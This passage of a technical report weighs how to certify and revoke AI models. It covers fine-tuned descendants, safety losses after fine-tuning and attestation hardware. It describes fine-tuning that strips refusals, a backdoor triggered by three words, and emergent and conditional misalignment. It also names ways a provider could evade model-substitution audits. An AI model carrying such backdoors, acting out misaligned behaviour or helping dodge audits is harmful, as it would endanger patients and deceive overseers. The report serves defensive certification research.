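Neither C2PA's guidance nor the March version of Sharif's draft has a rule for what to do about a fine-tuned model when someone withdraws its parent. C2PA's guidance lets a relying party see a model's ingredients, and check the model's status when it appears as an ingredient of an output. Sharif's draft covers revocation only for the keys that sign outputs. If somebody steals a key, the provider removes it from a published list and posts a signed notice, and users must reject outputs signed with it. The draft has no procedure for withdrawing the record of a set of weights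 or the records of its descendants.

### Blocking by hash and blocking by generation

Even if the certification body can't withdraw a signature, the hospital's software could refuse particular signed files. Personal computers have done this for years with Secure Boot, a feature of most modern PCs. The built-in firmware checks the signature of each program that runs before the operating system. According to WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, the firmware uses a list of permitted certificates and hashes and a list of forbidden ones.

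In 2020 a flaw called BootHole showed that the forbidden list could scale badly. The flaw was in GRUB, a program that starts Linux. Many organisations had signed their own builds of GRUB, often in several versions, and an attacker could use any of them. Microsoft couldn't revoke the certificate at the top of the chain, because that would have blocked too many unrelated programs. According to shim's *SBAT.md*, the design document for the scheme that followed, the response added 3 certificates and 150 hashes to the forbidden list. These took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a PC typically has for the list, so about three such incidents would fill it.

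A list of hashes also matches only the exact files on it. In *Booting With Caution*, Demirkapi (2024) advises researchers looking for bugs to search for unlisted variants of forbidden files.

The alternative, Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), works through shim, a small program that starts before GRUB on many Linux machines. Each signed program carries a component name and a generation number, both covered by the signature. The computer stores a minimum generation for each component, and shim won't load any program with a lower number. If GRUB is at generation 3 and someone finds a serious flaw, the developers fix it and label new builds generation 4. An update then raises the stored minimum to 4. This blocks every labelled build of generation 3 or below, including ones nobody has catalogued, without using more storage.

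Organisations that modify GRUB add a second name and number of their own. The design document gives the example of a fictional Vendor C, which merges the fix incorrectly and creates a new flaw in its own build. Vendor C corrects the mistake and raises its own number, so nobody else has to release anything. With the minimums set at 4 for GRUB and 2 for Vendor C, the results are:

| Build | GRUB number | Vendor C number | Result |
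|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRUB, before the fix | 3 | None | Refused |
| Original GRUB, after the fix | 4 | None | Starts |
| Vendor C, fix merged incorrectly | 4 | 1 | Refused |
| Vendor C, corrected | 4 | 2 | Starts |

SBAT relies on signers to number their builds correctly. Vendor C's faulty build was labelled 4 even though its fix was incomplete, which the document calls "a very likely scenario". A builder can also leave out the GRUB name and list only its own, in which case raising the GRUB minimum has no effect on its build. A signature stops outsiders from changing the label, but it doesn't guarantee that the signer was honest or careful. These failures are manageable because a limited number of organisations sign these programs, reviewers examine each shim, and a vendor that labels badly can have its own minimum raised or its key revoked.

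Blocking old versions can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In 2024 Microsoft released a Windows update that configured computers to refuse older generations of the GRUB bootloader. According to the blog mjg59, those versions had real vulnerabilities, and malware authors were interested in them. But *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions* (Burmashev, 2024) reports that updates that year left some computers with both Windows and Linux installed unable to start properly.

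Models could use a similar scheme. The triage model would carry the label "triage, 4", and the hospital's fine-tuned version "triage, 4; hospital, 1". Raising the triage minimum to 5 would then block the original and every labelled descendant, which is the inherited revocation that the lineage schemes lack. OMS reserves space for custom fields that could eventually hold the numbers. The benefit would be catching derivatives that nobody had listed. Saving storage, the original reason for SBAT, would hardly matter, since a million 32-byte hashes take up only 32 megabytes.

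However, a GRUB vendor can usually merge a fix into its own version, but the hospital can't merge a corrected parent into weights it has already trained. It would probably have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new parent and test the result again. A developer also can't be as sure that generation 5 of a model has kept all the fixes in generation 4, since retraining can bring old faults back. Enforcement is a larger obstacle. PC firmware blocks forbidden programs unless the owner turns the check off, but a clinic with stolen weights would run them on software that ignores labels. Generation numbers would be most useful to honest hospitals that want to know when to stop using a model.

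### Signing and verification in 2026

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and NGC was the first major hub to offer model signing. Signed models carry a badge. Google's hub, Kaggle, has worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

Hugging Face matters more because so many developers publish there. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists its safeguards as scans for malware, unsafe files and exposed passwords or keys. These scans don't establish who made a model. There doesn't seem to be a published count of signed models on Hugging Face, but its publishers have been slow to adopt other optional tools. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about 2 million models there, found that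 only 6.6% of those released with weights used the safer file format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022.

Signatures from relatively few publishers may be enough for wide coverage, because downloads are concentrated. The 198 popular repositories that Liu and Tsai examined came from only 61 publishers. If the hubs signed uploads automatically, as in the Kaggle prototype, those publishers would have little extra work.

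Getting users to check signatures may be harder. Browsers check a website's certificate automatically, but a user following NVIDIA's instructions must install a tool, download the model and its signature separately, fetch NVIDIA's certificate and run a command. The certificate comes from the same catalogue as the model, so an intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace all three files, and the check would still succeed for a first-time user. There are no good figures for how many people run the check.

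## What fine-tuning does to the claims in a certificate

After the hospital fine-tunes the triage model, the developer's signature no longer matches, but some of the certificate's claims may still be true.

A claim about origin, such as "this model descends from the certified triage model", stays true however much the hospital trains the model, though the hospital may have trouble proving it. Anyone with both the original and fine-tuned files can easily check a claim about the size of the change, such as "the hospital altered only the last two layers". Claims about behaviour, such as the error rate on life-threatening arrivals, matter most to patients, and fine-tuning can make them false without any obvious sign in the file. Experiments so far suggest that a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, and so that a certifier can't just measure the change instead of repeating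 the tests.

### Safety losses after ordinary fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether this training survives fine-tuning. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Afterward, its answers to 88.8% of the requests got the highest harm score, up from 1.8%.

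That was a deliberate attack, but harmless data also made the models less safe. Training on Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing 250 examples of safe answers into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still far above the original 5.5%.

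Both models are long out of date, but researchers have found similar losses in newer medical models. *SafeTune* (2026), the closest case to the hospital's, describes fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. The model's score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A hospital that retested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals. Adjusting the weights afterwards recovered much of the loss, but one badly calibrated attempt cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, so a repaired model also needs to be retested.

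*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the general Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one.

Medical fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. On the main measure in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the medical model UltraMedical was 59.6 percentage points worse than the model it was fine-tuned from, while another, Aloe, was 35.8 points better than its original. Aloe's makers had included safety examples in its training data. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found the opposite for models with the same names. UltraMedical was safer than its original, and Aloe was less safe. The two papers used different tests and may have used different versions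 of the models. A certifier therefore can't assume that a result from one safety test will hold on another.

### Narrow training and conduct elsewhere

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about other things. They called this emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the reported rate of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open Qwen model. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

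Patient records are unlikely to contain sabotage, but they may contain years of poor decisions. If nurses at the hospital routinely underrated chest pain in women, the fine-tuned model would probably learn to do the same. These experiments suggest that its behavior could also change in areas the records don't cover, though they don't show that ordinary human error is enough to cause this.

Models differ greatly in how easily this happens. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, Gemma-4-31B 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. The last two are the newest of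 the eight, which is encouraging. However, the training method reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, which may explain its result, and they trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. The length of the answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once. A fragile effect may be harder for a certifier to manage than a reliable one, because similar training runs could have different results.

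### Proving that a change stayed within limits

One response is to limit how far the hospital may change the weights, and to check this with the proofs from *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*. A model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of numbers. If W₀ is one of these matrices before fine-tuning and W* is the same matrix afterwards, the change is Δ = W* − W₀. The proofs, which keep the weights secret, cover three kinds of limit:

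- Norm-bounded: ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ε, where ‖Δ‖₂ is the length of the longest vector that Δ can produce from a vector of length 1.
- Low-rank: rank(Δ) ≤ r, where the rank is the smallest number of rows from which one can build every row of Δ by scaling and adding.
- Sparse: ‖Δ‖₀ ≤ k, where ‖Δ‖₀ is the number of entries that aren't zero.

Suppose a policy for a 3 × 3 matrix sets ε = 0.5, r = 1 and k = 3. The table shows three possible changes.

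| Δ, row by row | Norm | Rank | Nonzero entries | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 1 | 9 | Sparse |
| (0, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0), (0, 0, 0) | 5 | 1 | 1 | Norm |
| (0.1, 0, 0), (0, 0.1, 0), (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | Rank |

Each change is small by two of the measures but too large by the third, so a promise of a "small change" in a certificate needs to include the measure used.

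To prove any of these limits, the hospital first publishes a commitment to each set of weights, a short string that fixes the numbers without revealing them. For the rank limit, it then treats Δ as a polynomial in X and Y whose coefficients are the entries of Δ. The first matrix in the table becomes 0.1(1 + X + X²)(1 + Y + Y²), a function of X multiplied by a function of Y. Any change of rank r is a sum of r such products. The hospital commits to these functions. The verifier then picks random values for X and Y and checks that the sum of products equals the difference between the old and new polynomials at that point. The third matrix becomes 0.1(1 + XY + X²Y²), which nobody can write as a single such product, so a false claim that it has rank 1 would almost certainly fail. A false claim passes with probability at most D/q, where D is the polynomial's degree and q is the enormous size of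 the number system. The verifier's work grows with r but not with the size of the matrix.

The sparse proof works similarly. The verifier multiplies every entry of Δ by a random number, adds up the results, and compares the total with the total for just the entries the hospital says it changed. An undeclared change would almost always make the two totals differ. The verifier does this through commitments, so it never sees the entries.

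For a model with 7 billion weights, the paper reports a combined proof of 3.8 megabytes that takes about 310 milliseconds to check. A general-purpose proof of the same facts would exceed a gigabyte. The combined proof took 8.2 minutes to produce on one high-end graphics processor. According to the paper, models ten or more times larger will likely remain an engineering challenge.

The norm proof looks weaker than the paper claims. The hospital adds up the entries of Δ with random signs, repeats this m times, and proves that no total is larger than ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)), where δ is the permitted chance of error. If the hospital changed only one weight, every total is that change or its negative. With m at 5,000 and δ at one in a million, the threshold is 6.8ε, so the hospital could change one weight by more than six times the limit and still pass. The paper says its prototype rejects changes more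 than 10% over the limit, which is hard to reconcile with this formula.

The paper also argues that some structure of this kind is necessary. It claims that if a policy lets the hospital freely change a fixed fraction of the model's n weights, any one-message proof secure against a cheat with unlimited computing power must have length Ω(n), so it grows at least in proportion to n. Such a proof would save little over sending the model itself. The argument is only a sketch, and in it the verifier sees both sets of weights and could simply compare them. The paper acknowledges that the bound wouldn't rule out short proofs that rely on ordinary cryptographic assumptions.

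### Whether a small change keeps the same behaviour

The paper argues that these limits should improve safety because planting a hidden fault or removing safeguards typically takes a larger, higher-rank or denser change than ordinary fine-tuning. If so, an attacker who has to stay within the limits has fewer options. But other experiments suggest that a very low-rank change can be enough.

Many people fine-tune large models with adapters that add a low-rank matrix to some of the original matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-1 adapter for it needs only 8,192. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of several ranks for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on Betley's insecure code, then asked each model eight questions unrelated to programming. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. When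 they retrained all the weights on the same data, the share was about 0.3%. A certifier who allowed only rank-1 changes would therefore have accepted only the model that gave the most misaligned answers.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a small adapter doesn't have room to learn the narrow skill separately, so training strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has. Measurements of the model's internal activity fit this explanation, but it's an interpretation. The pattern also isn't general. Two smaller Qwen models showed no peak at rank 1, and retraining all the weights of the 32B model on openly bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, so high rank doesn't guarantee good behaviour either.

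Small changes can also improve a model. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter could give a reasoning model with 14 billion weights good safety behaviour while preserving its reasoning ability. Liu and Tsai planted a wrong answer with a sparse change, editing only the numbers for a single word.

The norm limit is harder to judge. Behaviour can't change if the weights don't, so a tight enough limit has to work, but it might also stop the hospital from teaching the model anything. Drake and Eberstadt tried penalising large changes while retraining all the weights on insecure code. Under the strongest penalty, the model no longer learned to write insecure code, and the rate fell from 9.9% to zero. Misaligned answers were equally rare with and without the penalty, at around 1% or below, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a norm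 limit would protect a model that would otherwise misbehave. Qi and colleagues found that more aggressive training settings generally did more damage, which is some indirect support for such limits.

*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* says that its method certifies changes in weights, not behaviour. A certifier therefore shouldn't apply the triage model's error rate to the hospital's version based on such a proof alone.

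### What the proof still offers

The proof is more useful for showing that the hospital left part of the system unchanged. A policy can set a separate limit on changes to each part of a model, including a limit of zero. Suppose the triage system includes a separate network that detects dangerous vital signs and alerts a nurse directly. If the hospital proves that it changed nothing in that network, the network's certified error rate still applies, provided the patients and settings are similar. This doesn't work for unchanged layers inside the network that the hospital fine-tuned, because changes in the other layers can still alter that network's output.

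The proof can also support a claim about origin. A signed lineage record depends on the builder naming the parent honestly, whereas a tight limit on the difference makes it hard to pass off an unrelated model as a descendant. But the clinic with stolen weights has no reason to produce a proof, and nobody can infer anything about a model's origin from the lack of one. The proof also covers only the weights the hospital committed to, which may not be the ones it is running.

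If the hospital fine-tunes the model repeatedly, it can chain the proofs, one for each step. Rejecting one proof then invalidates every later version, which gives an issuer a way to revoke a model's descendants that the lineage formats from C2PA and Sharif lack. However, ten changes of norm ε can total 10ε, and ten changes of rank 8 can total rank 80, so a certifier would do better to measure each version against the one it tested than against the previous one.

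### Testing every version

The certifier could instead test the model again after each round of fine-tuning. If the hospital's version correctly flags all of 299 life-threatening cases, the certifier can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, because a model that missed exactly 1 in 100 would have a 5% chance of passing (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). If it misses one case, the certifier needs 473 cases in total for the same confidence. The hospital has to keep these cases out of the training data, and it needs new ones if it uses the results to adjust the model. A hospital that updates its model every month could have to set aside a lot of life-threatening cases.

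A test can also miss behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When an added instruction asked for the answer in a Python code template, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the teaching version of the insecure code, which had seemed harmless in the original study, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar note about preparing a class.

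Hospital records also have a distinctive format, with standard headings and abbreviations. If the fine-tuned triage model misbehaved only on text in that format, a general chatbot safety test would probably miss the problem. The certifier should write its safety questions in the hospital's template as well as in plain language.

This is less likely to catch a deliberately hidden fault. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only if they ended with three chosen words. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without those words, close to the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of requests with them. A tester who doesn't know the words is unlikely to find them.

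A single overall score can hide changes too. Domingues and colleagues compared their detailed results with results on the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. Averaged over their eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on their scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. A certifier of the triage model would want separate error rates for different groups of patients and kinds of emergency.

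### Approving a range of versions in advance

Testing every version may be too slow for a model that changes often. A certifier could instead agree on limits in advance and let any version within them keep the certificate. Regulators already use related shortcuts, such as pre-approved change plans for medical software and an EU threshold for the computing power used in a modification.

*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* suggests setting the limits by running the intended fine-tuning several times, measuring the changes, and allowing changes up to two or three times the usual norm. This should avoid rejecting legitimate updates, but it doesn't establish that every model within the limits behaves well. The certifier can test only a few of these models, and the worst may not be at the limits. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, a certifier who allowed any adapter up to rank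 64 and tested only at rank 64 would have found 1.3% misaligned answers and missed the 10.4% at rank 1.

The training data also matters. With adapters of the same rank, Drake and Eberstadt found misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after training on insecure code and about 0.1% after training on secure code. A limit on rank would allow both. A range for the triage model would therefore also have to specify where the patient records come from, how the hospital checks them and which training method it uses. The certifier could still require a short test of each version, in case a new batch of records differs from earlier ones in a way nobody noticed.

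## Certificates tied to a running copy by secure hardware

Testing a fine-tuned model only protects patients if the operator runs the version that passed. Suppose a company runs the triage model on its own servers, and the hospital sends it patients' notes and gets ratings back. The hospital never has the weights file, so it can't check the hash. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term model substitution for when a company charges for one model and serves another. The company might use a smaller or quantized model to save money, or send requests to a different version when its servers are busy. *AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) compares this with companies in other industries that manipulated a product to pass an audit and then sold a more harmful one.

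Unless the company uses secure hardware to prove which model it is running, the hospital can only compare the answers it receives with those of the certified model.

### How attestation works

An attestation is a statement about what software or model a machine has loaded, signed with a key held in hardware. The chip's maker puts a private key in the chip, where software can't read it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the server starts, the chip hashes the firmware and other software being loaded, producing hashes called measurements. The program that serves the model then runs inside an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates, even from the server's owner.

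Weights are usually too large to load along with the enclave's starting software. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the measured software loads the weights afterwards, hashes them and passes the hash to the chip, which includes it in its signed report. The hospital therefore relies on the chip to identify the software and on the software to identify the weights.

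To check the service, the hospital's computer sends it a new random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the hash of the weights and the random number. The hospital's computer checks the signature with the chip's public key and follows a chain of certificates from that key to the maker. It then confirms that the random number is the one it sent and that the hashes match the triage model's certificate.

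A clinic that copies the weights to an ordinary computer can't produce such a report, because the private key is still inside the company's chip. It can't reuse an old report either, because the random number would be wrong. But if the clinic buys a server with its own secure chip, the chip will sign a genuine report with the same hashes. A relying party that accepts any genuine chip would learn that the clinic is running the certified model, but not whether it has permission. To exclude the clinic, the certificate has to name the permitted chips or their owners.

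Naming the chips also makes revocation more precise, because the certifier can remove one operator's chips from the list without affecting an honest hospital that has identical weights. However, the certifier has to amend the certificate whenever an operator replaces a server. Fine-tuning changes the hash of the weights, so the report no longer matches the certificate until the certifier approves the new version.

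The hospital also needs to know that its patients' notes reach the machine that signed the report. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave generates a fresh key pair and the report includes the public key, so the hospital can encrypt the notes for that enclave alone. Other services attach the report to a standard web connection, which seems less safe. In 2026 researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker could let a user check a genuine server while diverting the encrypted connection to a compromised server. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, they tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The affected systems included one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

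### Running the audit inside an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues also run the certifier's tests in an enclave. The company loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test questions, so the company can't train on the questions and the auditor can't copy the weights. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed report in a public log. The report contains the overall result and hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

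When the hospital later uses the service, the enclave checks that its loaded weights match the log and stops if they don't. Each rating comes with a signed report linking it to the patient's notes, the model's hash and the audit result. If a patient died after a wrong rating, the hospital could show a court which model had produced that rating.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon servers whose enclaves couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs). Generating 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on comparable processors without one and $0.12 on a GPU. At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and it was about a hundred times slower. The paper's summary gives the cost ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave.

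Most of that overhead came from running without a GPU. Cai and colleagues ran a model of the same size on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that supports enclaves. With 64 simultaneous requests, it produced 943 tokens per second with the protection on and 971 with it off, a loss of under 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was 15%. For a model that fits on one such GPU, overhead is therefore no longer much of an objection. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that this protection didn't yet work across several GPUs, which larger models need.

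Schnabl and colleagues had to quantize the model because memory was limited. They propose doing the conversion inside an enclave too, and publishing a report that links the original hash to the new one. This would help with the popular quantized files that Liu and Tsai examined, whose records were too incomplete for outsiders to repeat the conversion. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that a company could run the original model and rely on an audit of the quantized version. This is riskier, because an audit of one version may miss a fault in the other. In their tests, the quantized model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the original, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

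### AICert and workload certificates

AICert, the prototype that Aguirre and Millet described, uses attestation to record how a developer trained a model. Mithril Security built it after its PoisonGPT demonstration, in which the company edited an open model to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the change.

AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that measures the machine's software, from the firmware up to the training code and data. AICert runs the training and hashes the resulting weights. The TPM then signs a model card that ties the weights to the hashes of everything used to produce them. Millet's *AICert v1.0* explains that anyone with the training inputs can hash them and compare the results with the card. Millet describes the TPMs as virtual, meaning that software imitates the chip, so users presumably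 also have to trust whoever supplies that software.

If the hospital fine-tuned the triage model this way, the card could be better evidence of the model's ancestry than a lineage record the hospital wrote itself. Because the hashed inputs would include the original model, the hospital couldn't name a parent it hadn't used. But builders don't have to use AICert, and one with stolen weights would probably avoid it.

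An AICert card contains only a hash of the training data, so somebody still has to read the data to check whether it is copyrighted or biased. Millet is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that AICert can prove a model wasn't trained on such data. For patient records, the reader would probably have to be an auditor bound to secrecy. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* acknowledges that someone has to check the data, and warns developers not to use the tool in production. The card also remains true of a stolen copy of the model, and a remote user needs a separate attestation to know that a service has loaded the weights identified on the card.

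*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much larger scheme for countries that don't trust one another. It is meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so it wouldn't cover anything as small as a hospital. But it addresses a weakness of ordinary attestation, where an operator can show a genuine report for one job without disclosing another.

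In one proposal, each chip boots only approved system software, which signs a "workload certificate" for every job. The certificate might confirm that a particular model produced a particular text. The operator first declares whether the job is training or running a model, and where in memory the weights and data are. The system software checks this declaration against what the chips do, because an operator could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless output. It then tests whether the model obeys the agreed rules, or signs a log so that an inspector can run the tests later.

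The inspector must also check that the operator hasn't hidden any certificates. The chips can keep a tamper-resistant count of the certificates they sign, or the inspector can compare the certificates with the total computing time. For example, 1,000 chips running for 30 days use 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates account for only 650,000, the operator must explain the other 70,000. An operator might also connect chips that lack the required software, so the approved chips would check the certificates of any connected chips before working with them.

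This is a design rather than a finished system. Baker and colleagues expect that weights and data will be hard to identify if an operator has deliberately disguised them, and they doubt that the security features of current AI chips are strong enough.

### Tests for users with only remote access

If the company doesn't offer attestation, the hospital can ask the certifier to compare the service's answers with those of the certified model. Comparing a single answer isn't enough, because a model's wording is partly random. Answers can differ even with the randomness turned off. When Cai and colleagues turned it off, the commercial services' answers to 100 questions never exactly matched those of the same models running on the researchers' own machines.

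Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole sets of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sources is then

D = (average matches between two answers from the trusted copy) + (average matches between two answers from the service) − 2 × (average matches between one answer from each).

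Suppose answers are 50 tokens long and two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 12, then D = 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, as expected if both sources are the same model. If they match at only 9, D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether this could be chance, the auditor repeatedly pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a D of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the certified model.

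In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantization and similar changes 77.4% of the time in the median case. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 Llama services run by nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. The test flagged 11 of them, whereas a 5% false-alarm rate would explain only one or two. Some services differed from Meta's published weights by more than a different model would have. But a software error can also change a model's answers, so the companies behind the flagged services weren't necessarily cheating.

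A company could evade the test by using a quantized model for only some of its answers. Cai and colleagues found that when a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model, the test did no better than chance. One patient in five would then get a rating from an uncertified model. The company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues had more success comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each token, but many companies don't reveal these, and the auditor would need the model's weights.

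Auditors also need to distinguish a new model from a change of settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test that estimates what share of a service's answers come from something other than the claimed model. The table gives the test's results when every answer came from the changed system.

| What the service changed | Estimated share substituted | How often the test flagged it |
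|---|---|---|
| Temperature, slightly | 4% | 8% |
| Temperature, greatly | 11% | 30% |
| Temperature, to zero | 30% | 60% |
| How long the model reasons | 14% | 61% |
| The model itself | 53% | 78% |

The paper presents this as evidence that the test flags substitution but not honest adjustments. That interpretation is fair for small changes in temperature, but the test flagged a change in reasoning almost as often as a different model. It also estimated the substituted share at about half when the service had replaced the model completely. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also studies partial substitution, with 16 models from 10 families.

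*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to commercial models. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed detectably from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test shouldn't count as certification, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

AuthPrint, which works only for models that generate images, goes further by giving the certifier a secret. While it has access to the genuine model, the certifier picks some pixel positions at random, keeps them secret, and trains a second network to predict the values of those pixels from the whole image. To check a new image, the certifier compares the predicted values with the real ones and accepts the image if the average squared error is below a threshold. The predictions are accurate for the certified model's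 images and worse for those of a substitute, even one that differs only slightly. Yao and Juarez report that AuthPrint stopped every forgery attempt in their experiments, including attempts by a provider that held the original model.

The method assumes that the provider shows the certifier the genuine model at the start. It wouldn't work for the triage model, which outputs one of five ratings, so there are no pixels to predict. Like the other statistical tests, it identifies a model, not a particular copy, so images from a stolen copy would probably pass. However, the certifier runs the checking service, so it could stop accepting the model's images after revoking a certificate.

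Sometimes the company the hospital deals with only passes on answers from a larger model provider. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, suggest using notarised records of the company's encrypted connection to the provider. These would show that the answer came from the provider and that the company hadn't altered it. In their tests, this typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary request. The hospital must still trust the provider to run the model it names.

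### When attestation keys leak

Anyone who extracts the private key from a secure chip can sign reports on any machine, naming whatever software and weights they like. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers had used an attack called TEE.fail to obtain keys from Intel's and AMD's secure systems, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, which would let an attacker run AI models outside any enclave. Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix for TEE.fail.

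In September 2026 another attack forged reports on Intel machines. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, Intel and AMD said their products aren't designed to resist someone with physical access to the server. That may be acceptable to a hospital that rents machines in a large cloud company's guarded building and mainly worries about outside hackers. But the party most likely to substitute the triage model is the company running it, which may own the servers.

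If the maker knows which chip's key has leaked, it can revoke that key's certificate. This disables attestation on only that machine, provided that relying parties check the maker's revocation list more carefully than browsers check website certificates for revocation. But the maker may not know which chip is affected, because an owner who extracts a key from its own server has good reason not to report it. The maker then has to keep trusting all chips of that design or revoke them all, which would disable attestation for every honest operator that uses the design, much as DigiNotar's failure left honest websites without valid certificates.

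Recovery would also be harder than it was for those websites, which only had to get new certificates. If the flaw is in the hardware, a thief can extract a new key from the chip as easily as the old one. Baker and colleagues point out that most hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and that correcting one in AI chips could mean replacing millions of chips. Until the affected chips are replaced, a certifier could accept their reports only if the servers are in a building that it inspects.

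Makers can fix some flaws with new firmware. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed that a malicious cloud company could forge AMD's reports without physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, AMD has listed firmware updates for several generations of processors. Because an attestation covers the firmware, a relying party can reject a machine's reports until its operator installs the update, much as shim blocks old generations of GRUB. This works only if a machine with the old firmware can't sign as though it had the new firmware.

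### Trust in the chip maker and in the model

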